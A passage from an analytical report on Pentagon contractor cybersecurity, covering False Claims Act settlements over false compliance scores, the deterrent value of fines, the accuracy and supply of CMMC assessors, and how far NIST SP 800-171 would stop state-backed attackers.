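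Of the consultant's 72 proposed plans of action, 28 concerned only documentation, 13 were purely technical, and 31 were both. This lends some support to critics who say much of the standard is paperwork, but 44 of the 72 plans still required technical changes. MORSECORP took 22 months to raise its score from -142 to 110.

In December 2020 Georgia Tech posted a score of 98 that supposedly covered its whole campus. The government alleged that no campus-wide computer system existed and that the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. The university's Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defense research for the Pentagon, allegedly ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The university had approved this to satisfy the professor who headed the lab, according to the government's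 complaint, summarized in the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*.

Georgia Tech denied the allegations, and a spokesperson told CyberScoop that the government had mischaracterized the university's commitment to cybersecurity. The case depended on which network the score described, and an official looking at the score of 98 in SPRS could not have noticed anything wrong.

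| Supplier | Posted score | Assessed score | Points missing by its own account | Points missing by the assessor's (of 313) | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGZONE | 110 | -170 | 0 | 280 | DIBCAC |
| MORSECORP | 104 | -142 | 6 | 252 | A consultant the company hired |
| Georgia Tech | 98 | None | 12 | Not assessed | None |

In CyberSheath's 2022 survey, contractors reported an average score of -25. LOGZONE and MORSECORP had each posted a score above 100, but assessors scored both companies' networks below -140.

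### Cases that did not need a false score

Pennsylvania State University reported scores showing that it had not implemented some of the requirements, but it allegedly misstated when it would do so and did not pursue its plans for closing the gaps. The allegations covered fifteen Pentagon and NASA contracts and subcontracts between 2018 and 2023, according to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. The university said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing, as *Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims* reported.

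Contractors may set their own deadlines for closing gaps, even distant ones, but the Penn State case suggests that posting a date they do not intend to meet could count as fraud.

According to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, the government alleged that from 2015 to 2021 Raytheon did unclassified work for 29 Pentagon contracts and subcontracts on an internal development system that had no security plan and fell short of other requirements. Arnold & Porter's *Continued Focus on Implementation of NIST SP Controls* (2025) notes that neither the announcement nor the settlement agreement suggested that anyone had broken into the system. Raytheon's parent company sold the business in March 2024, and Mondaq's *DOJ Settles Another False Claims Act Case* reports that the buyer, Nightwing, took on the liability. That gives anyone buying a defense supplier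 a reason to check its security first.

Swiss Automation is the closest real counterpart to the machine shop in the earlier examples. The Illinois company makes metal parts for prime contractors, and it allegedly failed to protect the technical drawings for some of those parts. The government's theory was that Swiss Automation, which did not bill the Pentagon itself, caused the companies above it to submit false claims. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Swiss Automation lists nine purchase orders, and the company did not admit liability in it. The company allegedly knew that the security rules applied to subcontractors, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*.

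The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell Aerospace covers a single contract. The case concerned two internal networks, Grey and Gold, that allegedly fell short of the standard from April 2020 to December 2023. Rachel Tenney, an IT project management specialist, said she had repeatedly warned managers after hackers compromised SolarWinds software in 2020. She alleged that the company reprimanded her instead and escorted her out of its Minnesota office in August 2021, according to the Independent Tribune. Honeywell Aerospace, which became a separate company in June 2026, told reporters that it complies with all its security obligations and that it settled to avoid further litigation.

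The government joined only the part of Tenney's suit about security requirements, according to Nixon Peabody's *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps* (2026). Her most alarming claims, including one that the company had not reported cyber incidents, therefore deserve less weight than the settled ones.

Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, is the only one of the eleven whose case reached trial. Brian Markus joined as senior director of cybersecurity in June 2014 (The Record, *Rocket maker agrees to pay $9 million*) and sued in 2015. The company had reported state-sponsored hacking attempts but allegedly left out that the targeted systems did not meet minimum security standards (FCW, *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case*, 2022). Markus pursued the case himself, and the parties settled on the second day of trial (Justice Department,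 *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*).

Two more settlements followed in November 2026. The aerospace company ILC Dover agreed to pay $13 million. Its parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling and admitted no liability (Starks 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). A whistleblower had started that case too (Smoak 2026, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*). Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million over building equipment and services for four federal agencies, including the Pentagon (AiSeek 2026, *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations*, a summary of the government's announcement). The whistleblower, a former employee, is to receive $850,000.

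Only MORSECORP, Georgia Tech and LOGZONE allegedly posted a false score. The other suppliers paid to resolve allegations that they billed the government while breaking a security promise, and Penn State also allegedly misstated dates. The Justice Department has collected most of the money in these cases from suppliers it did not accuse of posting a false score.

### What the suppliers paid

| Supplier and settlement date | Paid | Of which restitution | Paid as a multiple of restitution | Whistleblower's share | Time from lawsuit to settlement |
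|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, July 2022 | $9,000,000 | Not announced | | $2,610,000 (29%) | About 7 years |
| Penn State, October 2024 | $1,250,000 | None stated | | $250,000 (20%) | About 2 years |
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | $4,600,000 | $2,300,000 | 2.0 | $851,000 (18.5%) | 2 years, 2 months |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | $8,400,000 | Not announced | | $1,512,000 (18%) | 3 years, 8 months |
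| Georgia Tech, September 2025 | $875,000 | $437,500 | 2.0 | $201,250 (23%) | About 3 years |
| Swiss Automation, December 2025 | $421,234 | $146,231 | 2.9 | $65,291 (15.5%) | 3 years, 4 months |
| LOGZONE, June 2026 | $507,144 | $253,572 | 2.0 | No whistleblower | 2 years, 4 months after DIBCAC's result |
| Honeywell, September 2026 | $2,042,518 | $972,628 | 2.1 | $375,823 (18.4%) | 4 years, 5 months |

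Restitution is the part of a settlement that repays the government's loss. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) treats LOGZONE's settlement as double damages, or twice the restitution, and notes that the company would have faced triple damages if it had lost at trial. Most suppliers with published figures paid about twice their restitution. Swiss Automation paid the smallest sum, which was nearly three times its restitution, and the government did not explain why.

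Nobody has published a method for calculating the loss either. LOGZONE's restitution was 37 percent of the $682,193 the Navy had paid it, although the government did not allege that anyone stole data. Penn State's agreement mentions no restitution. Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin* (2024) suggested that the lack of a breach might have made damages hard to prove. LOGZONE's settlement shows that negotiators can agree on a dollar amount for missing security even without a breach, but a judge might not accept that amount.

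Courts have rarely ruled on the merits of these cases. After the Georgia Tech settlement, the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *Schools Back in Session* that it had counted fourteen settlements under the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative and had not seen a defendant litigate beyond a motion to dismiss. Markus had sued Aerojet six years before the initiative began. Suppliers have a clear reason to settle, since a trial risks triple damages plus a penalty for each invoice. But some of them might have won, and even an innocent company could decide that settling is cheaper than fighting.

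In addition to their settlement payments, MORSECORP paid $198,616 for Berich's legal expenses, and Honeywell Aerospace paid $350,000 for Tenney's. The published agreements with MORSECORP, Swiss Automation, LOGZONE and Honeywell bar the companies from charging their settlement costs to government contracts, and leave the government free to bring criminal charges, pursue individuals, or exclude the company from future contracts. *DOJ Cybersecurity Settlement Highlights Continued FCA Enforcement Risk for Government Contractors* (2026), from the law firm Parker Poe, refers to criminal enforcement over alleged cybersecurity misrepresentations.

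### Who found the problems

Whistleblowers started nine of the eleven cases. A government assessment led to the LOGZONE case, and one supplier, Aero Turbine, reported itself.

**Whistleblowers.** Most of the whistleblowers worked close to the problems they reported. Besides Berich, Markus and Tenney, they included the former chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory and two members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team. A former director of engineering sued Raytheon, and a former quality-control manager sued Swiss Automation.

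Many small suppliers have no such employee. If the owner of a ten-person shop calculates the score alone, nobody else may know when it is wrong. The reward is also smaller at a small company. Jaime Gomez received $65,291 from the Swiss Automation settlement after more than three years, and his retaliation claim against the company was still unresolved when the parties signed. An employee weighing that outcome against a steady job might reasonably keep quiet.

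Because these suits are secret, a company can go on breaking the rules while the government investigates. Tenney sued in March 2022, and Honeywell's alleged violations continued for another 21 months. One of Swiss Automation's nine purchase orders dates from October 2023, fourteen months after Gomez sued. In the Penn State case, the parties asked the court for a long pause so that the Justice Department could finish investigating, according to *DOJ Continues Crackdown on Cybersecurity Compliance with $1.25M FCA Settlement* (2024). By the government's own account, sensitive information remained on badly protected networks while its lawyers built their cases. MORSECORP corrected its score only after a subpoena revealed the investigation.

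Government assessors at DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities by October 2024, but LOGZONE's settlement is the only one publicly known to have started with a DIBCAC assessment. Most of the scores they checked may have been roughly right. Officials may also have treated bad results as problems to fix rather than as possible fraud, or other investigations may still be secret. The Pentagon has not published enough to tell.

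This route would miss nearly all small suppliers, because DIBCAC reaches so few contractors. It could also miss a case like Georgia Tech's, in which the problem was a lab outside the network that the score described. Assessors who accept a company's account of its network boundaries can examine the wrong computers.

Aero Turbine, a contractor in Stockton, California, and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, reported their own violations to the government. Aero Turbine had allegedly not implemented important cybersecurity controls for two years. In mid-2019 the two companies had also given files containing sensitive defense information to a software company in Egypt that was not authorized to see them. They paid $1.75 million in 2025, and the government credited them for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm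 Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* reports that they paid about 1.5 times the damages, rather than the usual two times. On those terms, a company that cares only about the payment should confess only if it thinks the government is at least 75 percent likely to find out anyway (1.5 is three-quarters of 2), so one that expects to escape notice will stay silent. Companies that misunderstand the rules will not know they have anything to confess.

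MORSECORP's case shows a gap that none of these routes closes. An outside consultant measured the company's security accurately enough to produce a score 246 points below the posted one, but reported the result only to the company. Under the suspended phase of CMMC, a failing result from an accredited assessor would have kept MORSECORP out of any contract that required certification.

### Whether the fines would deter a company

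Suppose a small company has a network like LOGZONE's and its owner cares only about money. The Small Business Administration estimated that a small company allowed to assess itself could spend up to $388,600 to comply. If exposure costs the owner exactly what LOGZONE paid, complying is cheaper only when

chance of exposure × $507,144 > $388,600

The chance of exposure must therefore exceed about 77 percent. That figure counts only the settlement, so the table adds the other costs of exposure one at a time. It assumes $200,000 in legal costs, about what MORSECORP paid for its whistleblower's lawyers alone, and $300,000 in lost profit on future defense work. The last row assumes that LOGZONE billed the Navy monthly, which would mean 47 invoices.

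| What exposure costs the company | Total | Complying is cheaper if the chance of exposure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| LOGZONE's settlement | $507,144 | 77% |
| Plus legal costs | $707,144 | 55% |
| Plus lost profit | $1,007,144 | 39% |
| With triple damages instead of double | $1,260,716 | 31% |
| Plus the minimum penalty on each invoice | $1,933,192 | 20% |

No defense supplier has yet paid the amounts in the last two rows, because none has lost a cybersecurity case at trial.

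The chance of exposure is unknown, but by a rough calculation it is probably below 20 percent. About 39,000 companies a year win contracts with the 7012 clause. If only 1 percent of them, 390 companies, made security claims they knew to be false, the eleven settlements would represent about 2.8 percent of those companies. More cases are certainly still under seal, but even if there were eventually fifty settlements, the share would be about 13 percent.

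The calculation also leaves out the owner's option to quit defense work. LOGZONE's two contracts brought in $682,193 over about four years, and the estimated cost of compliance would have taken 57 percent of that, so a company in its position would probably do better to leave. If it earned a 10 percent profit on those contracts, lying would earn it only about $68,000 more than leaving, and a 13 percent chance of a $507,144 settlement would cancel that gain. The threat of a fraud suit may therefore make a very small supplier quit even when it is too weak to make the supplier buy better security, which supports the critics' worry about losing suppliers.

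Delay weakens the threat of a settlement. About five years passed between the earliest invoice in LOGZONE's case and the settlement. An owner who invested $388,600 at 8 percent a year instead of spending it on security would have about $571,000 after five years, enough to pay the settlement and keep $64,000. This calculation assumes that exposure is certain and counts no costs beyond the settlement.

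Larger suppliers have a stronger financial incentive to comply, because damages tend to grow with the value of the contracts while the cost of securing a network grows more slowly. If a company with the same network had billed ten times as much as LOGZONE and settled on the same terms, it would have paid about $5.1 million. Complying would then be cheaper than not complying if the chance of exposure were above about 8 percent.

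These sums leave out several things that matter to real owners. Managers may fear prosecution or losing their careers more than a company fine. Good security also protects the company's own designs and bank accounts. Many owners would not lie however much money it saved them. The $388,600 is also an upper estimate, and a company that already runs a decent network would spend much less.

### Why settlements cannot show how common false scores are

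A case becomes public only after someone notices a problem, reports it, and persuades lawyers to pursue it, and the supplier settles. Some cases drop out at each step, so the eleven settlements are a selected sample and cannot be used to estimate what share of contractors post false scores.

These cases are probably unrepresentative in more than one way. A score that is wrong by 280 points is much easier to notice and prove than one that is wrong by 20, so large misstatements are likely overrepresented. Small suppliers without security staff are likely underrepresented, since most cases start with an employee who understands the rules. The Justice Department's limited staff also affects which cases appear. The department collected more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025, according to Shumaker. That was less than 1 percent of its False Claims Act recoveries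 that year.

Large contractors, universities and small companies have all faced False Claims Act allegations over cybersecurity, so the problem is not confined to struggling machine shops. MORSECORP's admission and DIBCAC's assessment of LOGZONE show that a score can be wrong by about 250 points or more and stay in the Pentagon's database for over two years without the department correcting it.

The Pentagon already holds better evidence than the courts do of how accurate contractors' self-reported scores are. It could compare each score from a DIBCAC assessment with the one the contractor had posted beforehand, and publish the differences without naming anyone. DIBCAC prioritizes companies on important programs, so the results would not describe small suppliers well. But they would include contractors whose scores were accurate, who never appear in fraud settlements.

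## Whether outside assessors can check accurately and at scale

Outside certification improves on a self-reported score only if assessors judge networks correctly and there are enough of them to visit every company that needs a certificate. The Pentagon suspended the requirement before it could test either condition at full scale. Companies can still voluntarily buy a Level 2 certification assessment, and Secureframe reports that the head of the Cyber AB stressed this two weeks after the suspension.

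### How a Level 2 assessment runs

The company must specify what the assessors will examine before the assessment begins, under the program rule in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. For the machine shop, that would include the computers that hold Navy drawings. It would also include the tools that protect those computers, such as a firewall, according to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*, a law firm's summary of the proposed rule. If the shop keeps drawings in a commercial cloud, the cloud service must meet FedRAMP Moderate, a government security standard, or an equivalent.

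The shop then picks a private assessment firm from an online marketplace and pays it for the assessment. The firm must send at least two certified assessors, including a more experienced lead assessor. Another certified assessor who is not on the team reviews the quality of the work, according to eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*.

The assessors follow a NIST guide that breaks the 110 requirements into 320 objectives. They read documents, interview staff and test systems. For example, one requirement is to disable accounts after a defined period of inactivity. To meet it, a company must satisfy two objectives. It must have defined the period, and it must disable accounts when the period ends. An assessor might read the policy, ask the network administrator how it works, and then look through the list of accounts for one that belongs to someone who left last year.

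The assessment team meets with the company daily to review progress and presents its findings at the end, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025). A company that fails a requirement can submit more evidence during the assessment and for ten business days afterward, unless the assessment firm has already delivered its report. If gaps remain but the company qualifies for conditional status, it has 180 days to fix them and pass a second assessment. A company can also appeal to the assessment firm and then to the Cyber AB.

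The assessment firm uploads its result for every objective to a Pentagon database, so officials see more than the single total a company posts when it assesses itself. The company keeps the evidence for six years and gives the firm a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each file. Editing a file changes its hash, so an investigator can later tell whether the company altered its evidence. The Pentagon can also send DIBCAC to reassess a certified company, and DIBCAC's result overrides the certificate.

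An outside assessment is a much stronger check than a score the company calculates alone, but it still depends on which computers are in scope. An assessor who accepted a misleading boundary, like the one the government alleged in Georgia Tech's case, could accurately assess the computers inside it and never check the ones that handle the defense information.

### How accurate the assessors are

No public figures show how often Level 2 certificates are wrong. The best available evidence is about the earlier decision on which firms may issue them. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. Each firm had to meet twelve requirements, such as carrying insurance, passing background checks and having its own network assessed by DIBCAC.

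The auditors found that the Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of the eleven firms. Its chief executive thought the documents might have been lost when it changed computer systems in 2022. The Cyber AB also had not verified that the staff in charge of quality control at four firms held the required certification. The Pentagon had told the Cyber AB about that requirement but never put it in writing.

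The Cyber AB also had to confirm that each firm employed a certified assessor and a certified quality lead, or had them under contract. When a firm said these people were on its staff, the Cyber AB asked for their business email addresses and accepted any that matched the firm's usual format. It did this for the assessors at seven firms and the quality leads at ten. A person can keep an email address after leaving a job, so this check was little better than relying on the firm's own statement.

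The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three firms that wanted to become assessors, and disagreed with it about the requirement on inactive accounts at two of them. One firm, which had two employees, had not defined a period of inactivity, but DIBCAC decided that it met the intent of the requirement. The other firm's process covered individual accounts but not group accounts, which several people share. DIBCAC's parent agency later conceded the first mistake but disputed the second, because that firm's cloud system did not allow group accounts.

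The auditors disagreed with only two of about 330 judgments. But a firm that wants to become an assessor fails if it misses a single requirement, so by the auditors' reading, two of the three firms should have failed. Certification can therefore be unreliable near the pass mark even when assessors judge almost every requirement correctly. CMMC gives contractors slightly more room for error by letting them fix some small gaps later.

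The auditors' findings can't be generalized to other firms because of how they chose their sample, and a missing time limit at a two-person company poses little danger. The Pentagon also said it would reauthorize every firm before assessments under the present program began, and would confirm that quality reviewers were certified assessors. The firms that issued the later certificates may therefore have gone through better checks.

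The auditors still thought oversight was too weak. They made ten recommendations, and in January 2025 five were unresolved, four were agreed to but unfinished, and one was closed. They wanted the Pentagon to check for itself that each firm met every requirement before the firm could start work. The Pentagon's chief information officer preferred to rely on an international standard for accreditation bodies, which the Cyber AB did not have to meet until December 2026 at the earliest.

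### Whether there are enough of them

The Pentagon expected about 76,000 businesses to need a Level 2 certificate, renewed every three years. Rounding up to 80,000 businesses and assuming 100 assessment firms gives:

80,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 26,667 assessments a year

26,667 ÷ 100 ≈ 267 assessments a year for each firm, or just over five a week

The number of firms and assessors has grown quickly, but there are still few certificates. The figures below come from DoD OIG, GAO, Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026), and The Cyber AB (2026).

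| Date | Authorized assessment firms | Certified assessors | Level 2 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 48 | Not given | None under the present program |
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | Not given |
| May 2026 | 103 | Not given | Roughly 1,000, by one executive's estimate |
| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000 |

The number of assessors matters more than the number of firms, because a large firm can run many teams. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026), from a company that sells compliance services, assumes that a team of two can complete two assessments a month and that one quality reviewer can review four. Each team therefore needs 2.5 people, including half of a reviewer's time. On those assumptions, 1,100 assessors could form 440 teams and complete 880 assessments a month, or 10,560 a year.

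Assessing 80,000 businesses every three years requires 26,667 assessments a year, and estimated capacity is about 40 percent of that. At that rate, assessing every business once would take about seven and a half years. Keeping to the three-year cycle would take about 2,800 assessors. These figures are probably optimistic, since some certified assessors have other jobs and don't do assessments full time.

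The shortage might have been temporary without the suspension. The number of certified assessors rose by about 58 a month between December 2025 and August 2026, and at that pace it would reach 2,800 around the start of 2029. The Cyber AB had expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the phased rollout was due to finish. People paid for training and certification because they expected contractors to need assessors, and the suspension removed most of the reason to become one.

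### Long waits and idle assessors

Despite the long-run shortfall, Summit 7 argues that there are already enough assessors. In June 2026 it reported that, for eight months in a row, assessors had capacity for more companies than were ready to be assessed. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck*, also from a company that sells compliance help, reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February, about 8 percent of their capacity of 1,496.

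ISI Defense's estimate of capacity looks too high. Applying Summit 7's assumptions to the 633 assessors certified by December gives only about 506 assessments a month, but February's 125 would still be roughly a quarter of that. ISI Defense says the rest of the capacity goes unused because contractors aren't ready, which pushes assessors into advisory work and practice assessments.

Contractors have also complained of long waits. CyberSheath reported, around the start of Phase 1, that assessment firms were booking six to nine months ahead. Both accounts can be true if popular firms are full while others are idle, or if companies book early to give themselves time to prepare. CyberSheath also calculated that each assessment firm would have to complete about 118 assessments a month before November 2026. This assumes that all 118,000 companies it expected to need Level 2 certification would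 need it by the first day of Phase 2, but the Pentagon planned to add the requirement to contracts over several years.

The Pentagon's own forecast for the first four years adds up to only 7,512 assessments. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) lists the figures beside an estimate for medium and large companies, so they almost certainly leave out the small businesses that make up about three-quarters of the companies needing certificates. Even so, early progress beat the department's plans. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026) forecast that the total would reach 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a year earlier than the Pentagon had planned.

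Assessors were therefore not the main obstacle in early 2026, but they probably would have become one once tens of thousands of small companies needed certificates to keep their contracts.

In March 2026, four months before the suspension, GAO published a review of the department's planning for that problem. It found that the plans for CMMC fully covered six of seven elements of a sound strategy but fell short on the seventh, planning for outside factors that could stop the program from working. GAO named three such factors: whether the private sector could supply enough assessors, whether companies would leave defense work because of the cost, and whether the program could keep up with changes to NIST's standard. Updating the training and exams for a new version of the standard could take up to a year after the rules are final.

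Pentagon officials told GAO they had not assessed these factors because the department could not control them. They planned to use waivers if problems arose. GAO replied that a waiver lets a contract go ahead but does not relieve the shortage that made it necessary. The department's memorandum also said waivers would be inappropriate for work by contractors with clearance to handle classified information. Subcontractors to those companies would have needed certificates even if no assessor was free.

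GAO's one recommendation was that the department's chief information officer document the outside factors and plan for them, and the department agreed. The report supports the complaint that the Pentagon planned badly, but GAO did not estimate how many assessors the program would need, so the report doesn't show whether the program could have worked.

The Cyber AB's proposal to allow smaller teams would help. If one person, plus a quality reviewer, could do every assessment as fast as two, today's assessors could complete about 17,600 a year, two-thirds of the number needed. The gain would be smaller in practice because one person usually takes longer than two. The Cyber AB also wants the department to explore using AI to make assessments more efficient, but says humans must make the final judgment.

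More assessors might also lower prices, as contractors' advisers told Host. Little has been published on actual fees. The Pentagon's estimate of about $31,000 for a small company's assessor is a forecast, and GAO's range of $4,042 to $117,768 covers several kinds of assessment. On Summit 7's assumptions, an assessment takes 1.25 months of assessors' time, so a $31,000 fee would bring in about $25,000 per month of work. That has to cover pay, travel, insurance and overhead, so a firm that charges far less may be doing less work.

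### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A contractor that wants a certificate can choose among more than 110 assessment firms, and it will need a new certificate in three years. A firm with a reputation for strictness could lose customers to a more lenient one. The Cyber AB, which oversees these firms, has a similar conflict of interest because its contract with the Pentagon pays it nothing, while the firms pay it application and activation fees.

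Companies seeking CMMC certification choose and pay their own assessors, and the program's conflict-of-interest rules, in eCFR's *Accreditation Body*, deal mainly with other ties. Anyone who helped a company prepare for a CMMC assessment may not take part in that company's certification for three years. Assessors must disclose conflicts and report results accurately. The Cyber AB must investigate possible misconduct and tell the Pentagon about each new investigation within 72 hours. Its staff and directors must wait a year after leaving before they work in the program. These rules should stop assessors from reviewing their own advice.

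The strongest evidence on whether that arrangement matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The scheme had formal safeguards. Auditors had to hold technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for false reports. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

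*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then repeated 20 percent of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

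The repeat measurements showed how often auditors in each group misreported.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

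In the existing system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found that only 41 percent did. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. They also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the variation between factories, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the researchers assigned and paid them. This suggests that the payment system caused much of the misreporting, since dishonest auditors would presumably have cheated under both.

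The experiment tested all the changes as one package, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or higher pay. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, from a comparison that was not randomized, that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

Assessors probably invent results less often under CMMC than in the Gujarat scheme, because they must upload a result for each objective, companies must keep the evidence, and a false certificate could expose an assessor to fraud claims. But a lenient CMMC assessor may be harder to catch, because many security requirements call for judgment, whereas someone else can measure pollution again. The Gujarat results are good evidence that qualifications, time limits and the threat of losing a license may not be enough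 when the customer chooses and pays the checker, though they don't show how many CMMC certificates are wrong.

The Pentagon could copy much of the design without paying for the assessments itself. Contractors could pay their fees into a common fund, and the program office could assign each contractor an assessor at random from those with time available. This would also give work to idle assessment firms. Contractors would lose the chance to pick an assessor who knows their industry, although the program could limit the random selection to firms with relevant experience.

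Repeating 20 percent of assessments would be harder, since at full scale that means about 5,300 a year, and the Pentagon's 2020 plan had its own staff conducting only 110 high assessments a year. Smaller samples would still be useful. If DIBCAC reassessed 200 certified companies at random and found serious mistakes at 20 percent of them, the true share would probably be between about 14 and 26 percent. DIBCAC could also reassess a few of the most important requirements at each company instead of all 110 requirements. The reassessments would need to follow quickly, because companies can fix or neglect their networks between the two visits.

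### The alternatives to certifying everyone

The Pentagon's reform task force has discussed bringing back outside certification in a narrower form. In its response to the department, the Cyber AB considered government inspection and proposed shared secure systems. Each approach would require a different number of assessments.

| Approach | Assessments a year | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
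| Certify all 80,000 companies | About 26,667 | Covers every company expected to need a certificate | Needs about 2.5 times as many assessors as there are now |
| Certify only the 20,000 with the most sensitive information (an invented number) | About 6,667 | Within the capacity of today's assessors | The Pentagon must know who holds that information |
| Government staff assess all 80,000 | About 26,667 | Contractors don't choose or pay the assessor | More than 240 times the high assessments the Pentagon planned |
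| Small companies work inside shared secure systems | Depends on how many join and what the rules require | Each company has less to protect | A break-in could expose many companies at once |

Requiring outside certification for fewer companies looks the most practical. The rest would assess themselves and face random spot checks, which would catch some false scores without requiring thousands more assessors. But the Pentagon would have to choose which companies to certify by the information they hold instead of by their size or prominence, and that is difficult because it marks sensitive information inconsistently. If it misclassified a company that holds sensitive drawings, an attacker could look for them there, where nobody had checked the security.

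As the Cyber AB argues, the government can't realistically inspect every company, but it could inspect a small group. Assessing 1,000 companies every three years would take about 333 assessments a year, three times the number of high assessments the Pentagon planned in 2020. DIBCAC has admitted making a mistake on inactive accounts, which shows that government assessors also need someone to check their work, but a contractor can't replace them with a more lenient team.

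Shared systems would reduce the work for both companies and assessors. The Army has a pilot program to create a marketplace of such systems, according to GAO. Under the present rule, however, a shop's own equipment stays within the scope of its assessment if that equipment connects to an outside provider's system. Fifty shops sharing one system would therefore still need fifty assessments, although each could be smaller. The Pentagon would save more of the assessors' time if it let them examine the shared system once and then briefly check each shop.

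This arrangement suits an engineering office better than a factory. A machine that cuts turbine blades needs its instructions on the shop floor, and someone may have to copy them there from the secure system. The shop would still have to protect the machine, the copy and the people who handle it.

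## Whether meeting the standard would stop a state attacker

Meeting NIST SP 800-171 would probably stop many of the break-ins that US agencies have described at defense companies, but NIST did not design the standard to stop a state-backed group that keeps trying to get one company's files. The dispute over self-attestation, fraud suits and certification is about how the Pentagon can know that a contractor meets the standard. Knowing this matters much less if a foreign intelligence service can steal from a company that meets all 110 requirements almost as easily as from one that meets 30.

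### What NIST wrote the standard to do

The standard is meant to keep CUI confidential, as NIST repeated when it released the second revision. Federal agencies rate the harm from a security failure as low, moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). NIST based the standard on the federal requirements for the moderate level, according to Sekiteri.

NIST also left out some areas that federal agencies must cover on their own systems, including contingency planning (backups and recovery). DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tells contractors in training slides that the requirements are only "a subset of the controls" needed to protect CUI.

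NIST wrote in its supplement to the standard, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), that the 110 requirements are "not designed to address the APT". An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is an attacker with the skill and money to try several routes into an organization, adapt to its defenses and keep going for a long time. Most APTs work for governments.

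The moderate rating also fits a single drawing better than a large collection like the submarine files stolen in 2018, which officials thought would count as classified once combined.

### The steps the standard blocks

State-backed groups often use ordinary methods when those work. Between January 2020 and February 2022, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks, watched Russian state groups target companies cleared to handle classified work. CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* reports that the groups relied on "common but effective tactics" and sometimes kept access for six months or more.

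CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* describes a second case, in which attackers, probably from several advanced groups, had access to one defense company's network. Some of them had access from January 2021 to January 2022.

The table sets the steps in these two accounts against the standard. The points come from eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*.

| What the attackers did | What the standard requires | Points lost if missing |
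|---|---|---|
| Guessed or stole passwords | A second proof of identity | 5, or 3 if only remote and privileged users have it |
| Sent employees emails with malicious links | Security training; protection against malicious code | 5 each |
| Used known flaws in unpatched systems | Scanning for vulnerabilities; prompt correction of flaws | 5 each |
| Logged in through a former employee's account | Cutting off access when people leave; disabling inactive accounts | 5 and 1 |
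| Moved from one system to others | Control of traffic at key internal boundaries; no more access than each job needs | 5 and 3 |
| Copied out files over months | Keeping logs; reviewing them together; monitoring for attacks | 5 each |

Most of these requirements carry the heaviest penalty, so the scoring method gives companies roughly the right priorities. Both advisories recommend multifactor authentication first, and most contractors in the 2019 audit did not enforce it. The former employee's account also makes the auditors' disagreement with DIBCAC over inactive accounts seem less pedantic.

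The standard is weaker against the later steps. CISA advised companies to divide their networks by role and function, so that an intruder on a sales computer can't reach the engineering files. NIST SP 800-171 requires a company to control traffic at "key" internal boundaries but lets the company decide which ones are key. A company can therefore meet the requirement with a network that has few internal divisions.

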